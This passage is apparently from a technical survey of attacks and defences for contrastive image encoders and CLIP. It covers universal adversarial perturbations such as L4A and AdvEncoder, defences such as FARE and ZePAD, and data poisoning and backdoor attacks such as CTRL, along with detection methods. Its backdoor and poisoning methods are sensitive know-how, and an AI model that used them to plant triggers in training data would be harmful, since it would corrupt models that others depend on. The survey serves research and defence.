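The attacker computes a universal perturbation once and can then add it to any image with almost no further computation, but the same change has to suit many images. Suppose the most harmful direction for each image is a unit vector, and pairs of these vectors have an average cosine similarity of $c$. A step along their average then has a cosine similarity of about $\sqrt{c}$ with each image's most harmful direction. This is 0.8 for $c=0.64$ but only 0.1 for $c=0.01$.

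### Targeting the layers that fine-tuning changes least

If the user fine-tunes the encoder, the attack has to work on a network the attacker has never seen. *Pre-trained Adversarial Perturbations* (Ban and Dong, 2022) found that fine-tuning changes the weights of the first layers least. These layers detect edges and textures, which matter in almost any set of photographs. The paper's attack, L4A, therefore optimises a universal perturbation to make the first layer's activations as large as possible, rather than using the encoder's final output. The best version also optimises the perturbation on images of random noise with varying brightness and contrast, so that it depends less on the pretraining images.

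Ban and Dong made the perturbations with ImageNet, the pretraining dataset, and tested them on networks fine-tuned for ten classification tasks. The table gives the average error rate under attack, in per cent. MAE, which uses no negatives, trains a vision transformer to fill in hidden patches.

| Pretrained network | Best earlier attack | L4A |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101, SimCLR v2 | 59.34 | 72.20 |
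| ResNet-50, SimCLR v2 | 69.28 | 77.80 |
| Vision transformer, MAE | 77.69 | 95.30 |

These figures somewhat overstate the threat. They include images the network would have misclassified anyway, and the budget of 0.05, or about 13/255, is larger than the usual 8/255. Ban and Dong also tested each perturbation at four stages of its computation and reported the best result, which an attacker without access to the final task could not do. The averages also cover tasks with very different results. For ResNet-101, the error rate was 94.99% on photographs of pets but only 11.40% on house numbers.

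An attack that works well on the pretraining task may work less well after fine-tuning. On ImageNet, an earlier universal attack made ResNet-101 misclassify 94.62% of images, compared with 37.44% for the basic version of L4A. On the fine-tuned networks, L4A had the higher rate, at 66.95% against 59.39%.

Ban and Dong explain this by the similarity of the attack's gradients across images. The average cosine similarity was 0.61 for L4A and 0.0008 for the earlier attack. By the calculation above, a shared step would keep about 78% of its effect on each image with L4A and 3% with the earlier attack. But the earlier attack had the lowest similarity of the eight methods they compared and still came second on the fine-tuned networks. High similarity may help L4A, but it cannot be the only reason an attack transfers.

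### AdvEncoder: attacking without the pretraining data

L4A needs the pretraining images, which the publisher of an encoder may keep private. *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2023) introduced AdvEncoder, which can use an unrelated set of images instead. Its generator network turns a fixed random input into either a universal perturbation with a budget of 10/255 or a visible patch that covers 3% of the image.

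The generator trains on three losses. The first, based on InfoNCE, makes an attacked image less similar to its original relative to other images, much as RoCL's attack does. The second makes the two images differ more in fine detail, because an image's features can move a long way and still stay within its class. The third keeps the change to the image small.

Zhou and colleagues attacked ResNet-18 encoders from 14 pretraining methods. The table shows the attack success rate (%) for five of these methods, averaged over four classification tasks and two sets of images used to train the generator.

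| Encoder | CIFAR-10 pretraining, perturbation | CIFAR-10 pretraining, patch | ImageNet pretraining, perturbation | ImageNet pretraining, patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 66.74 | 93.62 | 73.26 | 93.26 |
| MoCo v2+ | 61.02 | 91.13 | 72.61 | 92.96 |
| BYOL | 84.32 | 89.99 | 76.05 | 93.79 |
| SwAV | 70.36 | 92.72 | 73.90 | 94.06 |
| Supervised contrastive | 88.35 | 81.89 | 66.88 | 93.38 |

SimCLR and MoCo v2+ resisted the perturbations better than BYOL, whereas Gupta and colleagues found BYOL harder to attack than SimCLR. The ranking also depends on the pretraining data. The supervised contrastive encoder was the easiest of the 14 to fool after pretraining on CIFAR-10 and the hardest after pretraining on ImageNet. These results give little reason to choose a pretraining method for its resistance to universal attacks.

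The patches worked on nearly every encoder. A patch can change the pixels in its small area by any amount, so training an encoder against small changes to every pixel does not prepare it for patches. The attacks also made image search less accurate. When the perturbation was added, a SimCLR encoder's score on a standard measure of retrieving images of the right class from STL-10 fell from 73.58 to 21.76.

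Zhou and colleagues also compared AdvEncoder with L4A on STL-10, using CIFAR-10 images to make both attacks. For SimCLR, AdvEncoder's perturbation succeeded on 55.87% of images and the best version of L4A on 53.56%. The gap was much wider for DINO, at 61.67% against 30.55%. L4A was designed to use the pretraining images, so the comparison supports AdvEncoder only for attackers who lack them.

An attacker can fool a classifier without having the exact encoder it was built on. In tests on traffic signs, perturbations made on one ImageNet encoder fooled classifiers built on other ImageNet encoders between 52% and 74% of the time. When the attacker's encoder was trained on CIFAR-10 and the classifier's on ImageNet, the success rate ranged from 22% to 64%.

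### How much fine-tuning protects the user

A user who trains only a linear classifier leaves the encoder unchanged, so an attack prepared against that encoder moves the features exactly as the attacker intended. Fine-tuning the whole network changes the features, but the L4A results show that this often gives little protection.

More fine-tuning can make a network more vulnerable to attack. On STL-10, one of Ban and Dong's networks had 95.38% clean accuracy and 55.02% accuracy under attack after five epochs. By epoch 19, clean accuracy had risen by 1.63 points, but accuracy under attack had fallen to 28.96%. A user who keeps the version with the best clean accuracy would therefore choose the more vulnerable one without noticing.

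*Downstream Transfer Attack* (2024), a study of vision transformers, offers a partial explanation for why attacks on a pretrained encoder can still work after fine-tuning. It compared the features of the same image in the pretrained and fine-tuned networks. The features were more alike for attacked images than for clean ones, which suggests that fine-tuning preserves the weaknesses the attack exploits. Networks stayed closest to the original when users trained only a small number of weights, a popular way to save computation, and according to the study, these networks are probably easier to attack.

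The study attacked layer 1 for MAE, but layer 8 for DINO and for a supervised transformer. This does not support L4A's practice of always attacking the first layer, since early layers may be the best target for only some encoders.

Adversarial fine-tuning protects against perturbations prepared in advance. In one later comparison on STL-10, a SimCLR encoder fine-tuned with TRADES scored 50.79% on clean images and 50.66% under AdvEncoder. The attack did almost no damage, but the clean accuracy is too low for most uses. Zhou and colleagues report that adversarial training before release only slightly weakened their perturbations and did not affect their patches. The two findings are compatible. The user's fine-tuning changes the network after the attacker has prepared the perturbation, but if the publisher makes the encoder robust before release, the attacker can download it and prepare perturbations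 against it.

### Keeping attacked features near the originals: FARE and TeCoA

The publisher can also release a more robust encoder. Much of the work on robust encoders concerns CLIP, the most widely used contrastive encoder, which OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP trains an image encoder and a text encoder together, with an image and its caption as the positive pair and the other captions in the batch as negatives. It can classify an image without further training by comparing the image's features with those of phrases such as "a photo of a cat".

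CLIP's low temperature, about 0.01, makes its label probabilities sensitive to small changes in similarity. If an image has similarity 0.30 to "cat" and 0.25 to "dog", a softmax over these two labels gives "cat" a probability of 99.3%. An attack that lowers the first similarity to 0.27 and raises the second to 0.28 cuts this probability to 26.9%.

TeCoA, which Mao, Geng and colleagues introduced in 2022, fine-tunes the image encoder on labelled images using ordinary adversarial training, with the text features as a fixed classifier. The attack lowers the probability assigned to the correct class name, and training raises it again. Because the loss depends only on similarities to the class names used in training, the encoder can lose information that other tasks need.

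Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, proposed FARE, which uses no labels. With $f_0$ for the original encoder, which stays frozen, and $f$ for the new one, FARE solves

$$\min_f\;\mathbb{E}_x\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\|f(x+\delta)-f_0(x)\|^2\right]$$

Because δ may be zero, this loss also keeps the features of clean images near their old positions. A user can therefore switch to the new encoder without retraining the classifier built on the original one. For example, the linear classifier described earlier tolerated feature shifts of up to 0.42, so it still gives the right answer if FARE keeps the features of every attacked version of an image within 0.3 of the original features.

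DeACL compares the student's attacked features with the student's own clean ones, whereas FARE compares all features with those of the original encoder. FARE's approach suits an encoder that many systems already use.

Schlarmann and colleagues trained TeCoA and FARE on ImageNet with budgets of 2/255 and 4/255. TeCoA was more accurate on ImageNet, whose labels it was trained with. FARE kept more of CLIP's clean accuracy on other datasets and in systems that connect CLIP to a language model. FARE is therefore the better choice when the publisher does not know the final task, as is usual with a public encoder.

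Ordinary CLIP encoders remained easy to attack in 2025. In *X-Transfer Attacks*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) made universal perturbations that fooled CLIP encoders not used in making them, as well as larger systems built on CLIP. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP on attacked images from the start and reported higher robustness than FARE and TeCoA, but this requires far more computation than fine-tuning a released encoder. Robustness is still usually tested with small pixel budgets.

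### ZePAD: three encoders instead of one

Users who cannot influence the published encoder can combine it with others. Lei, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Encoders*, describe such a defence, ZePAD, and claim that it does not reduce clean accuracy. ZePAD adversarially fine-tunes two public encoders pretrained with different methods, and trains a third with SimCLR on the user's own clean images. Each encoder has its own classifier, and the final prediction is a weighted average of the three.

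The weights depend on confidence. If $m$ is the highest class probability that a classifier gives, its weight is proportional to

$$m\,e^{3(m-0.5)}$$

Lei and colleagues expect the third encoder to be the most confident on clean images and the two robust encoders to be more confident than it on attacked images. If the three classifiers' highest probabilities are 0.95, 0.6 and 0.5, their weights are 74%, 16% and 10%, so the most confident classifier largely determines the result.

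Most tests of ZePAD used the AdvEncoder attack with a budget of 10/255. The next table shows what each part of ZePAD contributes when a DINO encoder pretrained on CIFAR-10 classifies photographs of ten kinds of animals. The figures are accuracy in per cent.

| Version | Clean | Under AdvEncoder |
|---|---|---|
| Original encoder alone | 85.01 | 35.46 |
| Three encoders, no adversarial fine-tuning | 90.84 | 59.40 |
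| Two robust encoders, no clean one | 84.51 | 72.47 |
| Full ZePAD | 91.66 | 74.71 |

Adding encoders without adversarial training provides 61% of the gain under attack, probably because the attacker made the perturbation for one encoder and the others respond to it differently. This helps against a perturbation prepared in advance, but an attacker who knew all three encoders could make one that fools them all.

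The claim of no loss in clean accuracy holds on average but not in every setting. Across 11 encoders pretrained and tested on CIFAR-10, average clean accuracy rose from 93.34% to 93.57%, but the supervised contrastive encoder's accuracy fell from 96.22% to 92.39%. The largest gains were on tasks unlike the pretraining data. On house numbers, average clean accuracy rose from 66.41% to 94.59%, most likely because the third encoder had trained on house numbers.

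ZePAD's gain in clean accuracy also depends on the baseline. Lei and colleagues criticise an earlier defence, Gen-AF, for lowering clean accuracy from 81.99% to 68.69%. In their comparison with Gen-AF on STL-10, ZePAD reached 82.07% with a SimCLR encoder, but their table lists 66.14% for the undefended encoder in that setting. If ordinary fine-tuning achieves 81.99% there, ZePAD preserves clean accuracy but does not improve it. ZePAD still did better than Gen-AF under the AdvEncoder attack, with 73.26% accuracy compared with 62.28%.

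In the hardest test, which Lei and colleagues call white-box, the attacker had both public encoders but not the user's third one. Average accuracy under attack was 80.05% on CIFAR-10 but only 52.35% on a 20-class subset of ImageNet. These figures are for universal perturbations and cannot be compared with accuracy under AutoAttack.

Lei and colleagues did not attack the whole combined system, but such an attack might exploit the confidence weights. The third encoder has had no adversarial training, so PGD could probably make its classifier 99% confident in a wrong class. If the two robust classifiers each gave the right class a probability of 0.6, the wrong prediction would have 73% of the weight and would become the system's output.

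In another experiment, Lei and colleagues used two adversarially fine-tuned CLIP encoders as the robust pair. Average accuracy under attack was 92.11% on STL-10. However, the attacker made the perturbations on smaller encoders such as SimCLR, so this result does not measure how well CLIP resists an attack aimed at it.

### Reversing an attack at test time

A defender can also leave the network as it is and try to repair each image before classifying it. *Adversarial Attacks are Reversible with Natural Supervision* (Mao, Chiquier and colleagues, 2021) found that attacks on a classifier also raise the contrastive loss, even though the attacker does not target it. Different crops of an attacked image match each other less well than crops of a clean one. The contrastive loss needs no label, so the defender can compute it at test time and search for a change to the image that lowers it.

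Mao and colleagues added a small contrastive network to classifiers that already had adversarial training, and trained only this addition, on clean images. When an image $x$ arrives, the defence makes several random views of it as positives and uses views of other images as negatives. It then takes 40 gradient steps to find

$$r=\arg\min_{\|r\|_\infty\le\varepsilon_v} L(x+r)$$

where $L$ is the contrastive loss, and classifies $x+r$. The repair budget $\varepsilon_v$ is twice the attacker's, so it is large enough to undo the attack completely. The defender cannot tell which images have been attacked and must repair all of them, which tends to lower clean accuracy as the repair budget grows.

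The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attacks of 8/255, in per cent, for three of the classifiers.

| Classifier | PGD, no repair | PGD, repair | AutoAttack, no repair | AutoAttack, repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 55.05 | 57.00 | 53.16 | 60.67 |
| Semi-supervised adversarial training | 62.30 | 64.64 | 60.22 | 67.79 |
| Adversarial weight perturbation | 63.67 | 64.21 | 60.58 | 67.15 |

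With the repair, all three classifiers do better under AutoAttack than under PGD, although AutoAttack is the stronger test without the repair. Because AutoAttack stops at its first success, many of its images probably lie just across a class boundary, where a small repair can move them back to the correct side. The seven-point gains are therefore weak evidence that the repair would work against an attacker who pushes images further or expects the repair.

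Mao and colleagues did consider such an attacker. They let the attack raise the classification loss $L_c$ while keeping the contrastive loss low, by maximising

$$L_c(x+\delta)-\lambda L(x+\delta)$$

Suppose one change gives a classification loss of 3.0 and a contrastive loss of 2.0, and another gives 2.4 and 0.5. With λ = 0, the attacker chooses the first. With λ = 0.5, the scores are 2.0 and 2.15, so the attacker chooses the second, which harms the classifier less but leaves less contrastive loss for the repair to reduce. In the experiments, larger values of λ removed the benefit of the repair but weakened the attack so much that λ = 0 did the most damage. Mao and colleagues conclude that the attacker loses whether or not the attack accounts for the repair.

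This conclusion depends on the attack Mao and colleagues chose. An attacker can run the repair during the attack instead of trying to evade it, computing how the repaired image would be classified and adjusting the original change accordingly. Mao and colleagues considered alternating between attack and repair but argued that the gradients would be unstable. Unstable gradients, like random noise, make an attack harder to compute but don't make the classifier safe.

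Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) tested nine defences that adapt at test time, including this one, with attacks designed for each. None clearly improved on the underlying adversarially trained classifier, and some weakened it. This result outweighs the gains in the table, because an attacker who knows the classifier's weights could also learn about the repair.

*CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (Xing, Zhao and Sebe, 2025) has since applied the idea to CLIP, changing each suspicious image at test time so that its features move away from where the attack left them. Such repairs may be more useful against universal perturbations, which an attacker prepares before knowing what the user will add. Mao and colleagues tested only attacks computed separately for each image, so their results do not show whether this is true.

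## Poisoned training data and backdoors

In a poisoning attack, the attacker alters some of the training data before the victim trains an encoder on them. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (Carlini and Terzis, 2021) studies two forms. Targeted poisoning makes the trained model misclassify one particular image. A backdoor makes it misclassify any image that contains a chosen trigger, such as a small patch, while the model works normally on all other images. A third form, indiscriminate poisoning, lowers accuracy across all images.

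A trigger can look like one of AdvEncoder's universal patches, but the encoder learns to respond to the trigger from the poisoned data, so it can be almost any pattern. AdvEncoder instead searches for a patch that exploits weaknesses the encoder already has.

This section covers attacks that only poison the training data. *Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking* (2026) separates these from attacks in which the attacker also controls the training. In BadEncoder, for example, the attacker plants a backdoor in an encoder and then publishes the encoder.

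### Why unlabelled data invite poisoning

Anyone can post images on the web, and the people who collect them for training rarely inspect them. *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* (Saha, Tejankar and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of SEER, a model trained on a billion public Instagram images. Inspecting every image would take about as much work as labelling it, which would remove the main advantage of training without labels. Automatic filters catch duplicates and obvious errors, but they are not designed to stop an attacker.

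In supervised learning, an attacker can put a trigger on photographs of cats and label them "dog". Without labels, the attacker can get a similar effect by choosing which images receive the trigger. If the trigger appears only on photographs of Rottweilers, the encoder can learn to associate the two. When the victim later trains a classifier with correct labels, the classifier learns to map the features of Rottweilers, and therefore of the trigger, to the class "Rottweiler".

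### Poisoned captions

An attacker who can add captioned images to CLIP's training data comes close to controlling its labels. Carlini and Terzis added images with misleading captions to Conceptual Captions, a set of three million captioned web images, and trained CLIP models on the result. With three poisoned examples, the model assigned a target image to the attacker's chosen ImageNet class about 40% of the time. With 15 poisoned examples in a set of 15 million images, the attack succeeded about 20% of the time.

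A backdoor required more poisoned images. With 300 of them, or 0.01% of the training data, the attack succeeded about half the time using a patch that covered 0.5% of the image, with no significant loss of accuracy on ordinary images. Pairs of unrelated images containing the patch had an average similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.1 for pairs of ordinary images.

The number of poisoned images seems to matter more than their share of the dataset. A backdoor from 300 poisoned images was about as strong in a dataset of 50,000 images as in one of three million, and a backdoor from 75 began to weaken only when the dataset exceeded one million. Collecting more data may therefore offer little protection. Larger networks were also easier to poison. An image encoder with 30 million weights consistently learned the backdoor, while one with one million never did.

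### How a shared trigger becomes a feature

Saha and colleagues showed that an attacker can plant a backdoor without using captions. They pasted a trigger covering about 5% of the image onto half the photographs of one target class in ImageNet-100, which was about 650 images, or 0.5% of the dataset. After pretraining, they trained a linear classifier on clean labelled images and added the trigger to the test images. The table shows how many of the 4,950 test images from other classes the classifier assigned to the target class, averaged over ten target classes. MSF resembles BYOL but also pulls an image towards its nearest neighbours.

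| Pretraining | Clean data | Poisoned data |
|---|---|---|
| MoCo v2 | 23 | 461 |
| BYOL | 15 | 1,442 |
| MSF | 13 | 830 |
| Jigsaw | 47 | 58 |
| Rotation | 49 | 63 |

The trigger has no special effect on an encoder trained on clean data (left column). With poisoned data, the attack succeeded on 9% of images for MoCo v2 and 29% for BYOL, and accuracy on images without the trigger did not fall. BYOL's figure is an average, and the number of images on which the attack succeeded ranged from 289 to 3,682 depending on the target class and trigger.

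These methods learn the backdoor because their loss pulls together the features of two views of the same image. Two random crops of a poisoned photograph may show different parts of the dog, but the trigger looks almost the same wherever it appears, so it is an easy way to match the views, like the colour shortcut that SimCLR's colour distortion prevents. The encoder therefore learns to detect the trigger, and because the trigger appears only with Rottweilers, their features become linked to it. Jigsaw and rotation prediction do not pull views together and learned almost no backdoor, although their features were also much worse.

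The backdoor depends mainly on views that share the trigger, rather than on the encoder linking a trigger in one view with a dog in the other. When Saha and colleagues let the trigger appear in only one view of each poisoned image, the count for MoCo v2 fell from 461 to 52.

Li, Pang and colleagues (2022), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning*, offer a simple model of the link. They assume that the features of a poisoned image $x_*$ are a mixture of the features of the clean image $x$ and the trigger $r$, with weights $1-\alpha$ and $\alpha$. If a plus sign marks the second view, the similarity that training tries to raise is

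$$f(x_*)\cdot f(x_*^+)=(1-\alpha)^2 f(x)\cdot f(x^+)+\alpha^2 f(r)\cdot f(r^+)+\alpha(1-\alpha)\big(f(x)\cdot f(r^+)+f(r)\cdot f(x^+)\big)$$

The last term grows when the clean image and the trigger have similar features. Suppose α is 0.3, the two clean views have similarity 0.9 and the two appearances of the trigger have similarity 0.95. The total is then 0.53 if the image and the trigger have similarity 0, and 0.78 if they have similarity 0.6.

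This calculation exaggerates the incentive, because the mixed vectors are shorter than length one and the contrastive loss rescales them. After rescaling, the similarity rises only from 0.91 to 0.94. The model gives the right direction of the effect but little information about its strength.

Measurements by Li and colleagues more directly support the link between the attack's success and how close images with the trigger lie to the target class in feature space. As they made the trigger stronger, the share of these images' nearest neighbours that came from the target class rose from zero to 100%, then fell back to zero. They attribute the fall to a very strong trigger dominating the features and separating these images from the target class. The attack's success rose and fell in the same way, but at slightly higher trigger strengths. In a supervised network it stayed near 100%, because the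 labels tie the trigger directly to the class.

Li and colleagues also suggest that self-supervised encoders resist adversarial examples because of the same invariance that makes the backdoor work. The results of Gupta and colleagues cast doubt on that resistance, at least for contrastive encoders.

### CTRL: a trigger that survives cropping

A random crop may cut off a patch, which makes it less reliable as a trigger. Li and colleagues' CTRL attack uses a faint repeating pattern that covers the whole image, so it survives most crops. The table compares the success rates (%) of CTRL and a randomly placed patch when 1% of the training images are poisoned.

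| Dataset | Trigger | SimCLR | BYOL | SimSiam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | patch | 33.2 | 46.2 | 53.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | CTRL | 85.3 | 61.9 | 74.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | patch | 4.2 | 6.3 | 4.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | CTRL | 68.8 | 42.3 | 83.9 |
| ImageNet-100 | patch | 10.2 | 7.6 | 5.5 |
| ImageNet-100 | CTRL | 20.4 | 37.9 | 39.2 |

CTRL was more successful in every comparison, but these figures come from tests in which the trigger was twice as strong as in the training data. The 99% success rate in the paper's abstract required a test trigger five times as strong as the one in training. When the trigger was equally strong in training and testing, Li and colleagues report success rates of 36% in one experiment with SimCLR on CIFAR-10 and 67% in another.

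A poisoning share of 1% can be large relative to a single class. It means 500 images in each CIFAR dataset, which is a tenth of the size of a CIFAR-10 class and the full size of a CIFAR-100 class.

Attacks have since become stronger. *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment* (2025) argues that earlier data-only attacks had limited success partly because they relied on the trigger and the target object appearing together. Its method also suppresses the other features of poisoned images, and the paper reports that the attack succeeds more often and resists common defences. *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* (2026) extends backdoor attacks to systems that group images without a separate classifier.

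### What a queue does to a backdoor

A queue of negatives might make a backdoor harder to learn. If 0.5% of the images are poisoned, a queue of 65,536 vectors holds about 330 from poisoned images. An encoder that represented these images by their trigger alone would give them all the same vector. A poisoned query would then match 330 negatives as well as its positive, so the positive's softmax probability would be at most 1/331 and the loss at least 5.8. To reduce this loss, the encoder has to keep other features that tell the poisoned images apart. BYOL has no negatives, so it lacks this pressure.

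This could explain why MoCo v2 learned a weaker backdoor than BYOL in Saha and colleagues' experiments, but no experiment has isolated the queue's effect. In CTRL's experiments on CIFAR-10, however, SimCLR was easier to poison than BYOL, even though it uses negatives.

The quality of the features may matter more. MoCo v2's clean accuracy was ten points below BYOL's. In *Defending Against Patch-based Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, Tejankar, Sanjabi and colleagues (2023) found that the backdoor strengthened as accuracy improved early in BYOL's training. A more accurate vision transformer trained with MoCo v3, which takes its negatives from the batch, learned a strong backdoor.

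### Indiscriminate poisoning

*Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks on Unsupervised Contrastive Learning* (He, Zha and Katabi, 2022) presents attacks meant to make the whole encoder worse. Such an attacker may own the data and want to publish images without letting others train on them.

Earlier poisons of this kind mostly fail against contrastive learning. They add noise that reveals an image's class, so a supervised network learns the noise instead of the image's content. One such poison cut a supervised network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 19.9% but left SimCLR at 91.3%, because SimCLR does not predict classes during pretraining.

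Contrastive poisoning gives the encoder a different shortcut. It looks for small changes δ that make the contrastive loss easy to reduce:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\min_{\|\delta(x)\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\mathbb{E}_x\,L\big(\theta;\,x+\delta(x)\big)$$

The inner problem here minimises the loss to make training too easy, whereas RoCL's maximises it to make training harder. The encoder learns to match two views by their shared noise. After training, two views of a poisoned image had almost identical features, but the features of two views of a clean image could be far apart.

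The table shows the percentage accuracy of a linear classifier after He, Zha and Katabi poisoned every training image with noise within a budget of 8/255. The noise was either different for each image or the same for all images in a class. Using the same noise for a whole class requires the attacker to know the classes.

| Encoder | CIFAR-10, clean | Per image | Per class | CIFAR-100, clean | Per image | Per class |
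|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 91.8 | 44.9 | 68.0 | 63.6 | 19.9 | 34.7 |
| MoCo v2 | 91.8 | 55.1 | 61.9 | 65.2 | 21.8 | 41.9 |
| BYOL | 92.2 | 59.6 | 56.9 | 65.3 | 41.9 | 39.2 |

He, Zha and Katabi conclude that a momentum encoder gives some protection, because the strongest attack on each method harmed SimCLR most. The evidence is clearer for BYOL than for MoCo, whose advantage over SimCLR under the strongest attack on CIFAR-100 was only two points. On CIFAR-10, the per-class noise harmed both BYOL and MoCo more than SimCLR.

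A momentum encoder does change what the attacker must optimise. The noise appears in both views, so it affects both the query $q$ and the positive $k^+$:

$$\nabla_\delta L=\left(\frac{\partial q}{\partial\delta}\right)^{\top}\nabla_q L+\left(\frac{\partial k^+}{\partial\delta}\right)^{\top}\nabla_{k^+}L$$

Normal MoCo training sends no gradient through the momentum encoder. An attacker who does the same loses that term of the gradient and adapts the noise to only one of the two networks. With per-image noise, MoCo's accuracy was 74.8% when the attacker used one term and 55.1% when the attacker used both. For BYOL, the figures were 79.9% and 59.6%. Noise made on SimCLR left MoCo at 82.0%, whereas noise made on MoCo cut SimCLR to 54.9%.

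He, Zha and Katabi did not test the queue separately, but it probably matters less than the momentum encoder. As with AMOC, new noise cannot change the stored negatives, and the shortcut mainly affects the match between the query and the positive.

Unlike a backdoor, this attack needs control of most of the data. With 20% of the images poisoned, SimCLR still reached 88.1%, about the same as training on the clean images alone. With 90% poisoned, it reached 59.1%, whereas training on only the clean tenth of the data would have given 70.6%.

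### Searching the data for triggers

PatchSearch, the method of Tejankar and colleagues, looks for poisoned images without labels or trusted data:

1. It trains an encoder on the suspect dataset and sorts the images into 1,000 clusters by their features.
2. For a sample of images, it finds the small region that most influences the choice of cluster, pastes this region onto other images, and counts how many of them switch to the same cluster.
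3. It concentrates the search on the clusters with the highest counts.
4. It trains a classifier on the 20 most suspicious patches, uses it to remove similar images from the whole dataset, and trains a new encoder on the rest.

The search found about 98% of the poisoned images in ImageNet-100. Between 40% and 52% of the images it removed were harmless, but they were too few to affect accuracy much. For the vision transformer, the search took 1.5 hours and training took about 16 hours.

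Tejankar and colleagues also tested i-CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another. The table shows the attack's success rate (%) with 0.5% of the data poisoned.

| Encoder | No defence | i-CutMix | PatchSearch | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v2, ResNet-18 | 14.2 | 2.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| BYOL, ResNet-18 | 42.0 | 7.4 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| MoCo v3, vision transformer | 34.5 | 4.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

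i-CutMix probably works by making the encoder rely on the whole image instead of one small region. Pasting a black box or random noise gave almost no protection, so covering part of the image is not enough.

The low figure for MoCo v2 with PatchSearch comes from data that Tejankar and colleagues cleaned with a different encoder, the MoCo v3 transformer, before training MoCo v2. When the search used the MoCo v2 encoder, only about half of the 20 images it ranked most suspicious were poisoned, because the backdoor was too weak to stand out. A defender may therefore need to train a more vulnerable encoder to find the poisoned images.

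PatchSearch also assumes that the trigger is a patch smaller than the object. CTRL's pattern covers the whole image, so no small region would reveal it. Other detectors also miss many images with CTRL's trigger. SCAn, which looks for unusual features, found 28% of these images, compared with 63% when a supervised network had learned the same kind of trigger.

A victim with some trusted images can train a new encoder to imitate the poisoned one on those images alone. In the experiments of Saha and colleagues, using a quarter of the dataset as trusted images removed nearly all of MoCo v2's backdoor but lowered clean accuracy from 50.1% to 44.6%, and using 5% lowered it to 32.1%. Fine-tuning on clean labelled data is less reliable. It reduced the attack's success rate on the MoCo v3 transformer from 34.5% to about 14%, but the CTRL attack's success rate on a SimCLR encoder fell only from 86.3%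 to 71.7%.

*Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry* (2025) tests a post-training repair against two backdoor attacks, CTRL and BadEncoder. *The Platonic Defense* (2026) covers encoders pretrained at large scale. A review, *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (2026), still identifies a need for defences that examine representations instead of labels.

### Whether adversarial training helps

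Adversarial training on inputs helps against indiscriminate poisoning, although He, Zha and Katabi write in their introduction that it cannot defend against their attack. In their own experiments on poisoned CIFAR-10 data, AdvCL raised accuracy from 44.9% to 79.3% with per-image noise and from about 68% to 82.3% with per-class noise. Fan and colleagues measured 80.85% for AdvCL on clean data, so the poison did little harm beyond the usual loss of accuracy from adversarial training. This is probably because the noise is limited to 8/255, and AdvCL trains the encoder to ignore changes of that size. AdvCL's guessed classes may also have helped, since they come from an ImageNet encoder that the poison did not affect.

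A simpler defence did better. It randomly drops a quarter of each image's pixels and reconstructs them from the rest, which destroys much of the noise. Accuracy reached 85.6% with per-image noise and 88.2% with per-class noise.

Adversarial training seems less likely to stop a backdoor. A patch changes the pixels it covers by far more than 8/255, and Saha and colleagues point out that the attacker does not compute it as an adversarial example. CTRL's fainter pattern might be easier to suppress, but Li and colleagues tested only random noise against it. CTRL remained effective with noise of up to 16/255 in the training images. At 25/255, its success rate fell to 16% and clean accuracy fell by 2.1 points.
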